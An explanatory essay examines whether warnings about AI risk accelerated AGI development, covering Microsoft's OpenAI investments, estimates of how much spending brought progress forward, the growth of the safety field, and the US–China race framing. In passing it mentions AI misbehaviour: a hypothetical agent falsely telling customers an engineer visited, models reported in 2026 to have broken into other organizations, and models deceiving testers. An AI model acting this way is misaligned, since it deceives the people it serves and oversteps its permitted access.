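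Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, suspected that OpenAI wanted to use the game to show how AI could crush humans, because Musk wanted people to worry about AI's power. If he was right, the wish to warn people led OpenAI to ask for one of the largest computing projects in AI. But he was guessing after a call with Brockman, and OpenAI had other reasons to win a famous game, since it wanted recruits and attention.

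### Why Microsoft invested in 2019

Two years later, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Nadella and Bill Gates why he had changed his mind in an email of 12 June 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI*, which came out in the US government's antitrust case against Google (Scott, 2019). He had been "highly dismissive" while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing at games, but became "very, very worried" when they used the same computing systems to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

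Scott's example was BERT, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. Google had published the design, but Microsoft took about six months to train its own version because its systems were inadequate. By then Google had had a year to put BERT into its products and move on to larger models. Scott noted that Google Search had improved by ten percentage points on a measure of question answering, and that Gmail's autocomplete was getting "scarily good". Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and wrote that it explained why he wanted the deal.

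Most of the four-page email is still secret, and the released parts don't mention AGI. Other records from that summer also suggest commercial motives. Scott and Hood told Microsoft's board that the company was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results, and that building its own program without OpenAI would be slow and risky. Hood expected Microsoft to make most of its money from Azure, not from OpenAI's profits. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI rather than invest in OpenAI.

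Microsoft and OpenAI talked about AGI in public. Altman said in their joint announcement that AGI would be the most important technological development in human history, and Nadella made a similar point. But for years their agreement contained a clause that could have cut Microsoft off from future models if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI. A company investing mainly to get AGI would have been reluctant to accept that clause, though Microsoft may have had to accept it to get the deal.

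Scott wrote the email long before Musk's lawsuit made Microsoft a defendant, but it isn't a complete record of his motives. He was trying to persuade colleagues, one of whom opposed the investment. Even if he had believed in AGI, falling behind in search might have been the more persuasive argument.

His email also suggests that belief in AGI influenced Microsoft indirectly. He admired the ambition of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, and thought it was driving everything from their chips to their data centers. OpenAI and DeepMind existed to build AGI. Microsoft could fear what their systems would do for a competitor even if it doubted they would succeed. We can't tell how large this effect was, because BERT came from Google's own language researchers rather than from DeepMind.

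### Who was willing to train GPT-3?

Within six months of the investment, Microsoft and OpenAI had built a supercomputer together, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3. GPT-3 had about 500 times as many parameters as the model Microsoft had struggled to copy. Amodei had wanted to use 10,000 chips, whereas the best of the first transformers had needed eight.

Google could have trained such a large model first, since it had invented the transformer and had more computing power than OpenAI. But it could profit from language models by making Search and Gmail a little better, and neither needed a model of that size. The people at OpenAI expected larger models to lead towards AGI, so they had a reason to pay for them before anyone knew what they would be good for. Fortune (2024) reports that Altman said in 2024 he didn't care whether OpenAI spent $500 million a year or $50 billion, because "we're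 making AGI". By then OpenAI was earning billions, so the remark is only weak evidence of how he thought in 2019.

Microsoft could fund OpenAI without sharing its belief in AGI. Scott told the board that Azure needed a customer whose demands would show it what kind of data centers to build. Google could learn this from its own researchers. OpenAI was useful to Microsoft because its pursuit of AGI led it to ask for more computing power than an ordinary business would want.

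Nadella testified that other potential investors had declined to invest in OpenAI, according to Quartz (2026). He had an interest in making Microsoft's risk look large, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had also invested in the new for-profit company. But GeekWire reports that Microsoft had supplied 85% of the capital. If that share includes Microsoft's whole $1 billion, everyone else had put in less than $200 million. Microsoft funded most of the experiment because of its rivalry with Google, but Altman and his colleagues would probably not have proposed it if they had only wanted to sell software.

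### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months. Early in 2023 Altman told Nadella that OpenAI had run out of computing capacity and so had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. He later described the release as a "research preview" of existing technology.

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google already had a comparable conversational model called LaMDA, which it had shown in May 2021 but not released to the general public. Google's managers worried that false answers would damage its reputation. A chatbot that answered questions directly might also have drawn people away from the search pages where Google sells advertising, a risk OpenAI didn't face because it had no search business.

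Google and its rivals then responded within weeks. In February 2023 Google announced a chatbot called Bard, Microsoft added one to its search engine, Bing, and Meta released a language model called Llama to researchers. Baidu followed with its own chatbot in March. These companies could see, without any argument about superintelligence, that tens of millions of people wanted the product.

Microsoft and OpenAI began negotiating the $10 billion investment of January 2023 the previous summer, before the release of ChatGPT, which is often thought to have prompted it. In April 2022 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire's reporting from the trial. IBM had let Microsoft supply the software for its personal computers, and Microsoft became the stronger company. In January 2023 Microsoft's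 president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion.

Microsoft's investment put pressure on OpenAI to earn revenue. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, testified that the goal people there mentioned most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman had told her they needed it to keep Microsoft investing. OpenAI expanded its sales team, and after ChatGPT came out, Nadella encouraged Altman to start charging for it soon. OpenAI may have hurried partly because it feared a careless rival would build AGI first, but it would have hurried anyway because it needed the next $10 billion.

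### Does talk of AGI still attract money?

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that talk of AGI attracts investment through deep hype, which he defines as long-term overpromising about a future too distant for anyone to check the claims now. Ordinary hype usually fades when a product disappoints. But AGI has no agreed definition, date or business plan, so its supporters can always postpone it and keep raising money. Venture capitalists encourage this because they make most of their money from a few enormous successes.

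He thinks frightening stories about AGI help justify investment as much as hopeful ones. If AGI could save or destroy humanity, an investor can present an extreme gamble as a duty. His main examples are Microsoft's $10 billion investment and OpenAI's April 2025 funding round of up to $40 billion, which valued the company at $300 billion. He also cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that generates at least $100 billion in profits.

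Belsunces Gonçalves relies mostly on public statements by founders and companies, which show what they told investors but not why the investors paid. Microsoft's private records suggest that at least one of his main examples had a more ordinary explanation, since the board had a forecast of its return. He dates AGI's arrival in the mainstream to 2018, when OpenAI made it the company's stated mission, but Google, Facebook and Baidu had already been paying for deep learning for years. His argument fits venture capitalists better, because they invest in companies with little revenue to examine.

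Investors now have revenue as another reason to invest. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI brought it more than $30 billion in revenue between 2023 and 2025, including from cloud services and Microsoft's own AI products, according to a report in The Information cited by GeekWire. But a Microsoft executive testified that the company's total spending related to OpenAI would pass $100 billion by June 2026, so investors still have to believe the business will grow much larger. They can believe that without expecting AGI, since selling AI to every office in the world would be enough. Talk of AGI may still persuade them to invest more or wait longer for a profit.

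The investments of 2011 to 2013 are the best evidence of what companies would have done if nobody had been trying to build AGI, because DeepMind was small and OpenAI did not exist. They leave little doubt that companies would have paid for deep learning, but they don't show when an ordinary business would have risked a fortune on a single general-purpose model, since OpenAI did it before any of them had to decide. After 2014, commercial research and the pursuit of AGI became too closely connected to compare. Sutskever, for example, joined Google when it bought Hinton's company, then left to build AGI at OpenAI, using a design that Google had developed for translation.

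## What would have happened without the warnings?

Companies would have funded deep learning anyway, but someone had to be the first to invest heavily in one general-purpose model. Without the warnings, that investment might have come later, from a different company, or from people who had thought less about what could go wrong.

If, without the warnings, Google had released the first popular chatbot two years later than OpenAI did, and had employed nobody to study how people might lose control of AI, the world would have had more time to prepare but might have done less with that time.

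The answer also depends on which warnings we imagine away. If just Yudkowsky and Bostrom had chosen other careers, someone else would probably have given similar warnings, as Posner did in 2004. The effect is larger if we imagine that nobody warned at all, but that scenario is less plausible. Most people who have estimated the effect don't say which scenario they mean.

### Why losing a founder usually means a delay

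If several groups were ready to try to build AGI, losing one founder would only have delayed the attempt until someone else stepped in. The delay depends on how many other potential founders there are and how keen they are. Suppose each has a 20% chance of starting in any given year. The average wait is five years if there is one such person, just under three if there are two, and about a year and a half if there are five. Few people wanted to build AGI in 2010 and many more did by 2016, so losing DeepMind would probably have caused a longer delay than losing a later lab.

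Considering founders one at a time can mislead us about the effect of the warnings. If Musk had not funded an AGI lab in 2015, some other rich reader of Bostrom might have done so. But without the warnings, that reader would have had less reason to act too. We could find that every founder was replaceable and wrongly conclude that the warnings made no difference, even though they had motivated both the founders and their replacements. The only substitutes who count are people who would have tried to build AGI without the warnings. Hassabis was probably one, and Hinton, Sutskever and Yann LeCun were already working on neural networks for other reasons.

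"Someone would have done it anyway" is also a convenient belief for people building AI. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* points out that the few alignment researchers have little time to rebut each such claim, so a weak one can easily go unchallenged.

### Guesses from six months to forty years

The view that the warnings backfired predates ChatGPT. In a 2021 podcast, *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, described the opinion of his friend Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist. Nielsen thought one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI was to cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up AI in general. Berger did not say that Nielsen was right, or that faster progress was clearly bad, but he had not seen effective altruists grapple with the possibility. Issawiki's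 *Unintended consequences of AI safety advocacy argument against AI safety* gives a stronger version of the argument, in which the advocates increased work on AI's capabilities without making AI any safer. Someone could accept that the warnings sped up AI but still think they made it safer.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, reached a similar conclusion about his own community. His organization, Lightcone, had opened an office in Berkeley for people working on AI risk and related causes, and in January 2023 he told them why he was closing it. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) reprints his messages. He thought that ideas about alignment, along with the rationalists and effective altruists, had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He also believed, though he felt quite uncertain, that they had a "quite large counterfactual effect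 on AI timelines", meaning how soon AGI will arrive.

One of Habryka's reasons was that people who worried about AGI seemed to be responsible for much of the progress towards it. Another was that learning about the danger did not seem to make people hesitate, and often made them more excited about AGI. He also guessed that safety research on human feedback had removed an obstacle to selling language models, which brought in a lot of investment and might have set off a race between Microsoft and Google.

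The first of these reasons has another possible explanation, which Habryka mentions but thinks somewhat less likely. A community that attracts clever people who are open to strange ideas will contain many who would have advanced AI anyway. His testimony carries some weight, because he had spent nearly ten years building the community he was criticizing. He had also written down the first two reasons in October 2022, before the collapse of FTX further shook his trust in effective altruism. But even then he suspected that some of his gloom came from feeling out of place as the community changed.

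He gave no number, and someone asked whether he meant 6 to 48 months or more than a decade. One person thought there was only about a 3% chance that the community had sped things up by more than ten years. Another guessed about five years. A third was surprised because they had assumed people meant 10 to 40 years.

The person who raised the question thought the warnings had affected when AGI research started much more than when it would finish. Without them, the video game market would still have funded faster chips, and someone would eventually have noticed what larger models could do. On this view, even a ten-year head start would bring AGI forward by less than four years.

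Others think the effect was smaller still. Long before Yudkowsky was well known, philosophy classes covered the idea of thinking machines, IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, and Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were predicting when computers would overtake people. In this view, Yudkowsky mainly introduced founders to funders somewhat sooner than they would otherwise have met. One person who holds it guesses that without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement for them, AI in 2025 would have been six months to a year behind where it was.

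A critic replied that technologies don't advance on a fixed schedule, since solar and nuclear power both stalled for long periods when investors lost interest. That is a good reason not to treat progress as inevitable. But solar and nuclear power had to compete with cheap coal and gas, while a good chatbot had no close substitute.

The opposite view is that AGI depends on a small number of believers. According to *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down*, written after language models had become fashionable, no major organization outside those three labs had a solid plan for AGI. If all three had closed, the idea might have died with them, as a good start-up idea can when nobody else takes it up. In a later discussion, someone guessed that stopping the three labs would delay AGI by 5 to 10 years, and gave the example of o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before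 answering. Many researchers had been trying similar methods, but other companies invested heavily in them only after OpenAI showed that they worked.

This is good evidence that the leading labs set the pace, but weaker evidence about the effect of the warnings. Alec Radford's work on GPT was unpopular before it succeeded, and AI might well have developed more slowly if he had retired early. But there is no sign that he did this work because he feared extinction. We also can't use an estimate of what would happen if three established labs closed to work out what would have happened if they had never opened, because other people might have filled the gap years ago.

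### How much time does extra spending buy?

A simple calculation can narrow this range a little. Suppose that without the warnings, the most anyone spent on computing to train a model would have grown by a factor of *g* each year. Then a lab appears that spends *k* times as much as anyone else would have spent that year. The others would have reached the same level after *t* years, where *g*^*t* = *k*. So the lab brings results forward by

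*t* = ln *k* / ln *g* years.

| The lab spends | Others' spending grows fivefold a year | Threefold | Twofold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much | 0.7 years | 1.0 years | 1.6 years |
| 10 times as much | 1.4 years | 2.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 200 times as much | 3.3 years | 4.8 years | 7.6 years |

GPT-3 was ten times as large as any earlier model of its type, so the second row is a reasonable starting point. Amodei wanted 10,000 chips for GPT-3 when a few dozen seemed a lot, which is closer to the third row. Neither comparison measures spending directly. Both also rest on the assumption that the warnings caused all of OpenAI's ambition, although Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had other reasons to want a large model. If OpenAI would have spent a third as much without any fear of AI, *k* falls from 10 to about 3, and the effect of the warnings is at most 1.6 years in the table.

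The answer depends heavily on *g*, which nobody can observe because actual growth includes whatever the worried labs added. If ordinary companies had seen no reason to build larger models and had raised their spending by only 10% a year, a tenfold jump would have put OpenAI 24 years ahead. People who believe the effect was decades long must be assuming something like this.

Cheaper chips make such a long delay unlikely. If the computing that a dollar buys doubled every two years, a fixed budget would buy ten times as much in less than seven years. If budgets also doubled every year, the 3.3 years in the table would fall to 2.2. So a delay of several decades would require chips to stop improving, or everyone to ignore an increasingly cheap experiment for many years.

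The formula leaves out the effect a lab has on its rivals. ChatGPT led other companies to spend more, so spending grew faster. Suppose spending grew fourfold a year for five years. If it would otherwise have grown threefold a year, companies would end the period about 1.3 years ahead of where they would have been. If it would otherwise have only doubled each year, they would be five years ahead. Demand from AI companies also leads chipmakers to invest more, so the race may have caused part of the fall in prices.

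It also leaves out ideas. Computing power is of little use until someone knows what to do with it, and OpenAI's scaling laws let companies estimate what they would get for their money. But a lead in computing may not last until AGI. If AGI needs a discovery that more chips can't speed up, a lab could build today's models three years early and still not reach AGI any sooner.

A single tenfold jump plausibly brought progress forward by one to three years. A speedup of five years or more would require that companies would otherwise have been very slow to try larger models, or that the race greatly increased later spending. This is a rough bound on the effect of one lab's spending, and the warnings account for only part of that effect.

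### Who would have built it, and how carefully?

The warnings probably affected who leads the field more than when it reached its present state. Without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the leaders would most likely have been Google's own researchers, Microsoft, Meta and some Chinese companies.

One writer on LessWrong has imagined a history without the warnings. AlexNet still appears, and engineers still invent the transformer while working on translation, but nobody describes the resulting models as general or tries to make them as large as possible. Cloud companies sell them as office software. Models trained with as much computing power as the first ChatGPT arrive only in 2025. When an automated agent starts closing customers' complaints by falsely claiming that an engineer has already visited, the company apologizes and buys better monitoring software. The large companies then discover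 what bigger models can do. Chips are much better by this time, and by 2028 the companies have nearly caught up with forecasts of fast AI progress from our own world. By then AI runs much of the economy, and hardly anyone has studied how to control it.

The writer admits that this is a story and not evidence. Its fast ending also depends on a convenient event unrelated to the warnings. During the pandemic, pressure from European regulators helps make the Dutch company ASML license its chipmaking technology to other firms, so chips are plentiful when companies suddenly want them. Without that, the companies might have taken years longer to catch up. But the story shows that a world without the warnings might have had a late, sudden rush instead of a steady, unhurried advance.

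It is less obvious that companies would have been more careless without the warnings. Google held back its chatbot LaMDA partly to protect its reputation, while OpenAI, whose founders had feared a catastrophe, released ChatGPT. An ordinary company with customers to lose may test its products carefully, but it has much less reason to prepare for a danger that no customer has experienced, such as a model that deceives its testers. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after their models broke into other organizations, but Google and Meta apparently did not. So without the warnings, companies might have released their products more slowly but done less to prepare for losing control of them.

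### What did the warnings gain?

Anyone who blames the warnings for the labs also has to credit them for the safety field, because the same essays, conferences and donors contributed to both. A critic who says that OpenAI would not exist without the warnings is imagining a world in which nobody spread these ideas, and far fewer people would be working on AI safety in that world. Habryka made this point in a 2026 discussion about recruiting for the field, although he still found it plausible that the whole effort had done more harm than good.

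Defenders of the warnings can't consistently argue that someone else would soon have founded the labs but that nobody else would have founded the safety field. As AI improved, some researchers would have begun to worry without reading Yudkowsky, particularly once models started behaving badly. If the warnings brought forward both AGI and the study of its dangers by three years, they gave safety researchers no extra time before AGI.

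There is some evidence that the AI safety field would have grown more slowly without projects to bring people into it. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, an article by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) surveyed several hundred people working on AI safety. More than 60% named a specific project of this kind as one of the most important influences on their choice of career. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a member of the team that ran the survey, concludes that such projects have had large and predictable effects. But Coefficient Giving is the field's largest funder, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Someone can also truthfully call a course or conference important even if they would probably have entered the field without it.

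The field has also supplied people to governments. *Best practices already exist* (2026), by the founder of a training program called ML4Good, reports that about 150 of the program's roughly 400 alumni work on AI safety, some of them at the European Union's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute. The founder advises readers to discount this because it comes from the program's own founder, and credits a decade of such recruitment for the existence of competent government agencies. The essay also counts 39 members of the US Congress, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats, who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. ChatGPT must account for some of that increase, because politicians were bound to talk more about AI once their voters were using it.

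The danger is also easier to believe when the people running leading labs are worried about it. When Altman or Amodei says that AI could cause a catastrophe, a politician cannot easily dismiss the idea as science fiction. If the field had been led by executives who did dismiss it, campaigners would have had to argue against the only people with firsthand knowledge of the best models. Some campaigners reply that the executives have made campaigning harder by acknowledging the danger while continuing to build. But they are comparing what the executives said with what the same people could have said, whereas the question here is who would otherwise have held their jobs.

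How much these gains are worth depends on how many people would have used the extra time. One participant in the discussion of Habryka's messages would not have given up LessWrong's whole history for five more years, and guessed that without the site there would have been about a hundredth as much direct effort on the problem. As a less extreme example, if the warnings increased the number of safety researchers from 100 to 1,000 but brought AGI forward from 15 years away to 10, the larger group would do 10,000 person-years of work before AGI arrived, compared with 1,500 for the smaller group. Without the warnings, the field would have needed about 670 researchers to do as much work in 15 years.

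This counts every year of work as equally useful, which is too generous to the larger group. Ten researchers can't always do in one year what one can do in ten, especially if the work is theoretical and each result depends on the last. Legislators and the public also need time, and they can't make up for a lost year by hiring. But much current safety research consists of experiments on advanced models, and nobody could have run those experiments before the models existed, even with a few extra years.

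Comparing all of the warnings with none of them is also a poor way to judge particular decisions. A critic can welcome Bostrom's book and the safety field and still think Open Philanthropy should not have given $30 million to OpenAI. The field could have grown without that grant, so its achievements don't excuse the grant if it was a mistake.

### Does recruiting people for AI safety still speed up AI?

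Some people who enter the field to make AI safe end up making it more powerful. In the 2026 discussion, one participant answered this worry with made-up numbers. If 10,000 researchers work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a program adds 500 to each side, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. The ratio is the right measure if progress on each side is proportional to the number of researchers. In that case, AGI would arrive about 5% sooner, but safety researchers would have done 43% more work by then.

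The benefit disappears if each of the 500 capabilities recruits does as much as ten ordinary researchers. Most won't, but the founder of a successful lab can easily do far more. People who count DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as products of the safety movement therefore often judge it harshly, while people who look only at its training programs usually approve of it. One survey of alumni of MATS, a program that trains safety researchers, found 49% working in alignment or control jobs, 29% doing independent alignment research and 1.4% in capabilities jobs. Another count found eight safety jobs for every capabilities job, a lower ratio but still far better than the even split in the example.

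New recruits may also matter less to the race than early ones did. In 2008 Yudkowsky accounted for a large part of the serious discussion of AGI, so anyone he interested in building it added significantly to a tiny group. Now nearly every AI researcher has heard of AGI and companies spend billions on it, so one more person who hears the argument from a friend is unlikely to change much.

The main objection to this is that many researchers talk about AGI only because it has become respectable. People who think hard for themselves about where AI is going can speed it up much more, because they work out what to build next. According to one participant in the debate, Anthropic caught up with OpenAI and DeepMind from far behind partly because its staff took seriously the idea that AI could improve itself, while most researchers elsewhere still found it embarrassing. Safety programs look for such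 independent thinkers, so Habryka judges the programs by where they send people. He expects a program to do harm if it mostly sends recruits to jobs that reward them for building more powerful AI, and to do good if its recruits are rewarded for helping others understand what is happening.

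## How did AGI become a contest between the United States and China?

OpenAI's founders feared Google first and began to worry about China as well in 2017. In November 2024 an official American commission asked Congress to race to AGI. People who had worked on AI risk supplied some of the reasoning, but the two countries had been competing over AI for years before officials talked about superintelligence.

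### From rapid progress to a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) mentions his roots in effective altruism. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised concerns about its security, according to a course page from Aalborg University. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that moves from a forecast about computers to one about governments.

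Leopold Aschenbrenner expected companies to keep spending more on computing, and thought they could have AGI as soon as 2027. They would then use it for AI research. He thought a hundred million copies might make a decade's progress in a year, so superintelligence would arrive about a year after AGI.

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compared a one-to-three-year lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. He thought China could still compete, partly by stealing American work. He predicted that without better security, the labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He warned that if China built superintelligence first, a totalitarian government might rule the world permanently.

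In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner concluded that the US government would take charge of AGI development. He forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected the government to work with the labs much as the Pentagon works with Boeing, rather than nationalize them outright. He also forecast that superintelligence would exist by 2030.

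Aschenbrenner said he was predicting a government AGI project, not recommending one. But he also called the project the only sane option and wanted it to start early, so officials could easily read his prediction as advice. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts his premises about spending, AGI and military importance but disputes that a government takeover follows from them. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where the United States has loosened some export controls instead of locking the technology down. Aschenbrenner later founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he also has money at stake.

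Aschenbrenner (2024) called controlling AI much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable problem, and warned that failure could easily be catastrophic. He did not trust competing companies to take enough care. He proposed that the United States build a large lead, part of which it could give up to gain time for alignment research. But in one of his scenarios, officials see warning signs and consider delaying a training run by three months, then learn that their lead is gone because China has stolen their model and is racing ahead.

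*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives other reasons to doubt Aschenbrenner's plan. He seems to assume that China would not attack before America finished, and that the United States could then intimidate China or overthrow its government without unacceptable harm. He also assumes that an American government with superintelligence would care enough about safety to use its lead for safety work.

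### The commission's proposal

Five months after the essay appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It proposed ways to pay for this, such as multiyear contracts for AI and data center companies. The recommendation contained no evidence that China had a similar program. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the balance of power, and that China was racing towards AGI. That history is a reason to want AGI first, but not evidence that China was racing.

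The commissioners may have taken the idea of a new Manhattan Project from Aschenbrenner. The timing fits, but the comparison was common enough that they could have found it elsewhere. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before his essay brought it into the mainstream. In May 2023, Samuel Hammond called in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, whereas the commission proposed one to acquire AGI.

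### How much came from the warnings?

The idea of a decisive strategic advantage came from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Aschenbrenner applied much the same idea to two particular countries.

Bostrom's idea gives the contest a finish line. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that countries do not race to a level of GDP, because the country in second place can carry on and perhaps catch up later. A country has far more reason to hurry if it expects the winner to dominate everyone forever.

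But governments had plenty of reasons to compete over AI before they took up this idea. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan worried Musk, so in this case national rivalry influenced OpenAI rather than the other way round. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his Senate testimony in April 2018 included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. That October, Xi Jinping told senior officials to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

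In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, told Congress that America was not prepared to compete in the AI era. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Economic and military fears are enough to explain most of this. *What Does Winning Look Like?*, from SCSP, a think tank that Schmidt founded after the commission, describes a future dominated by China, with lost markets, a weaker American military, insecure chip supplies and the spread of authoritarian government. All of these could happen without superintelligence.

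People worried about AI had some part in these earlier policies. In 2019, Open Philanthropy funded a new research center at Georgetown University that studied AI and the chip industry. The center's first director, Jason Matheny, sat on the 2021 commission. It would be hard to show that the chip restrictions depended on these people, since Washington had already restricted the Chinese company Huawei for other reasons.

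The warnings therefore probably did not create the rivalry, but they changed what some people thought the two countries were competing for. Some military writers now accept both the case for racing and the warnings about risk. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, calls on the free world both to win the race to AGI and to avert the existential risks that would remain whoever won. The commission's recommendation included only the aim of winning.

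### What supporters of racing assume

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the view that a country should race to AGI for its own good:

1. AGI, or something about as powerful, is technically feasible soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its rivals do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. Every country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
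4. Another country is already racing, or is likely to.

If AGI is many decades away, there is little reason to take risks for it now. Kannegieter (2024) argued that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for the sake of argument that AGI could come soon, and also accept that it matters who dominates.

They are less sure that the first country to build AGI would dominate. If AI improves in many small steps, a country one step ahead may have no decisive advantage. It might need to be at step 30 while its rival is at step 15. Leads that large are hard to keep when rivals can train models on a leading model's answers or steal the model itself. AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, and keeping out the best-funded government hackers takes level five. Until security improves,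 American companies that speed up their own work may also speed up China's.

Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Such comparisons are rough, since systems with similar test scores may differ in ways that matter more to an army. Military power also depends on mass-producing weapons such as drones, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software.

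A supporter of racing can answer that these gaps will stop closing once AI improves itself, because a lead of a few months could then become enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is possible, but they think such rapid progress would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

Rendall and his colleagues agree that it is reasonable to fear permanent totalitarian rule, but they note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator in the United States. Aschenbrenner worried about this too, but mainly that company executives might become able to stage a coup. He trusted the constitution, the courts and the army's traditions to restrain a government. Those protections have worked for a long time, but they rely partly on officials and soldiers who can refuse an illegal order, and a government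 with obedient superintelligence might not need their help.

### Is China racing to AGI?

In October 2026 Rendall and his colleagues concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They found neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they saw no obvious sign in China's public statements or actions that it wanted to reach superintelligence before the United States. A year earlier, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had observed that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and developers were releasing many leading models for anyone to download.

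Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote both papers, the second with Rendall, so the two are not independent. Both also rely on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, who found that neither Chinese rhetoric nor the public evidence on investment supported the claim of a race. A secret program might leave little public evidence, but silence can also reveal one, as it did when American physicists stopped publishing on fission. Chinese companies still publish many of their best models, which would be odd in an all-out race for a decisive lead.

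Some evidence points the other way. In April 2025 Xi called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. Gao Wen, a Chinese computer scientist, wrote in *People's Daily* that year that AI was the "strategic commanding height" in the competition among major powers. Abiri also cites China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which dropped a plan to license every service in advance, as a sign that the government wanted to help its companies compete. In October 2025 NBC News reported that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

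Most of this shows that China wants to lead in AI, as its government has said since 2017, but not that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. Xi's speech was largely about making China self-reliant, which any government might want after losing access to foreign chips. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, do say they are trying to build AGI. Their statements are weak evidence of a national program, but the American race also began with companies rather than the government. As Abiri points out, outsiders see little of how Beijing makes policy, so confident claims either way deserve suspicion.

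Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in such a race either. It has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would make little sense if officials expected the first country with AGI to rule the world.

### The companies' part

Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *When the chips are down*, which he published with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim in April 2026, discusses technology companies and their leaders as power brokers in the supposed race. Rendall and his colleagues cite this work in saying that much of the lobbying comes from the industry. They compare the lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. They add that some of the people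 involved probably believe what they say.

The companies' statements support part of this account. Abiri quotes OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the American government, which described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The submission also argued that state laws on AI could weaken the economy and national security. Google's submission described a global competition and asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Companies that dislike regulation have a reason to talk about China whether or not China is racing.

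The industry has also combined this argument with warnings about AI. In July 2023 Amodei told Congress that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years. He also argued that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries. Senators could accept his warning and still conclude that the country should keep developing AI.

### Would restraint work?

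Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show how assumptions affect the choice between racing and holding back. They score each outcome for two countries and ask readers to focus on the order of the scores rather than their exact size.

| View of the race | Both hold back | Only one races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 each |
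| A race is more dangerous than supporters think | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| Winning may also bring no decisive advantage | 3 each | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |

In the top row, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2 instead of 3. In the bottom row, a country gains nothing by racing against one that holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the other country races. A government with any doubt that its rival would hold back would still race, unless its own restraint made the rival less likely to race.

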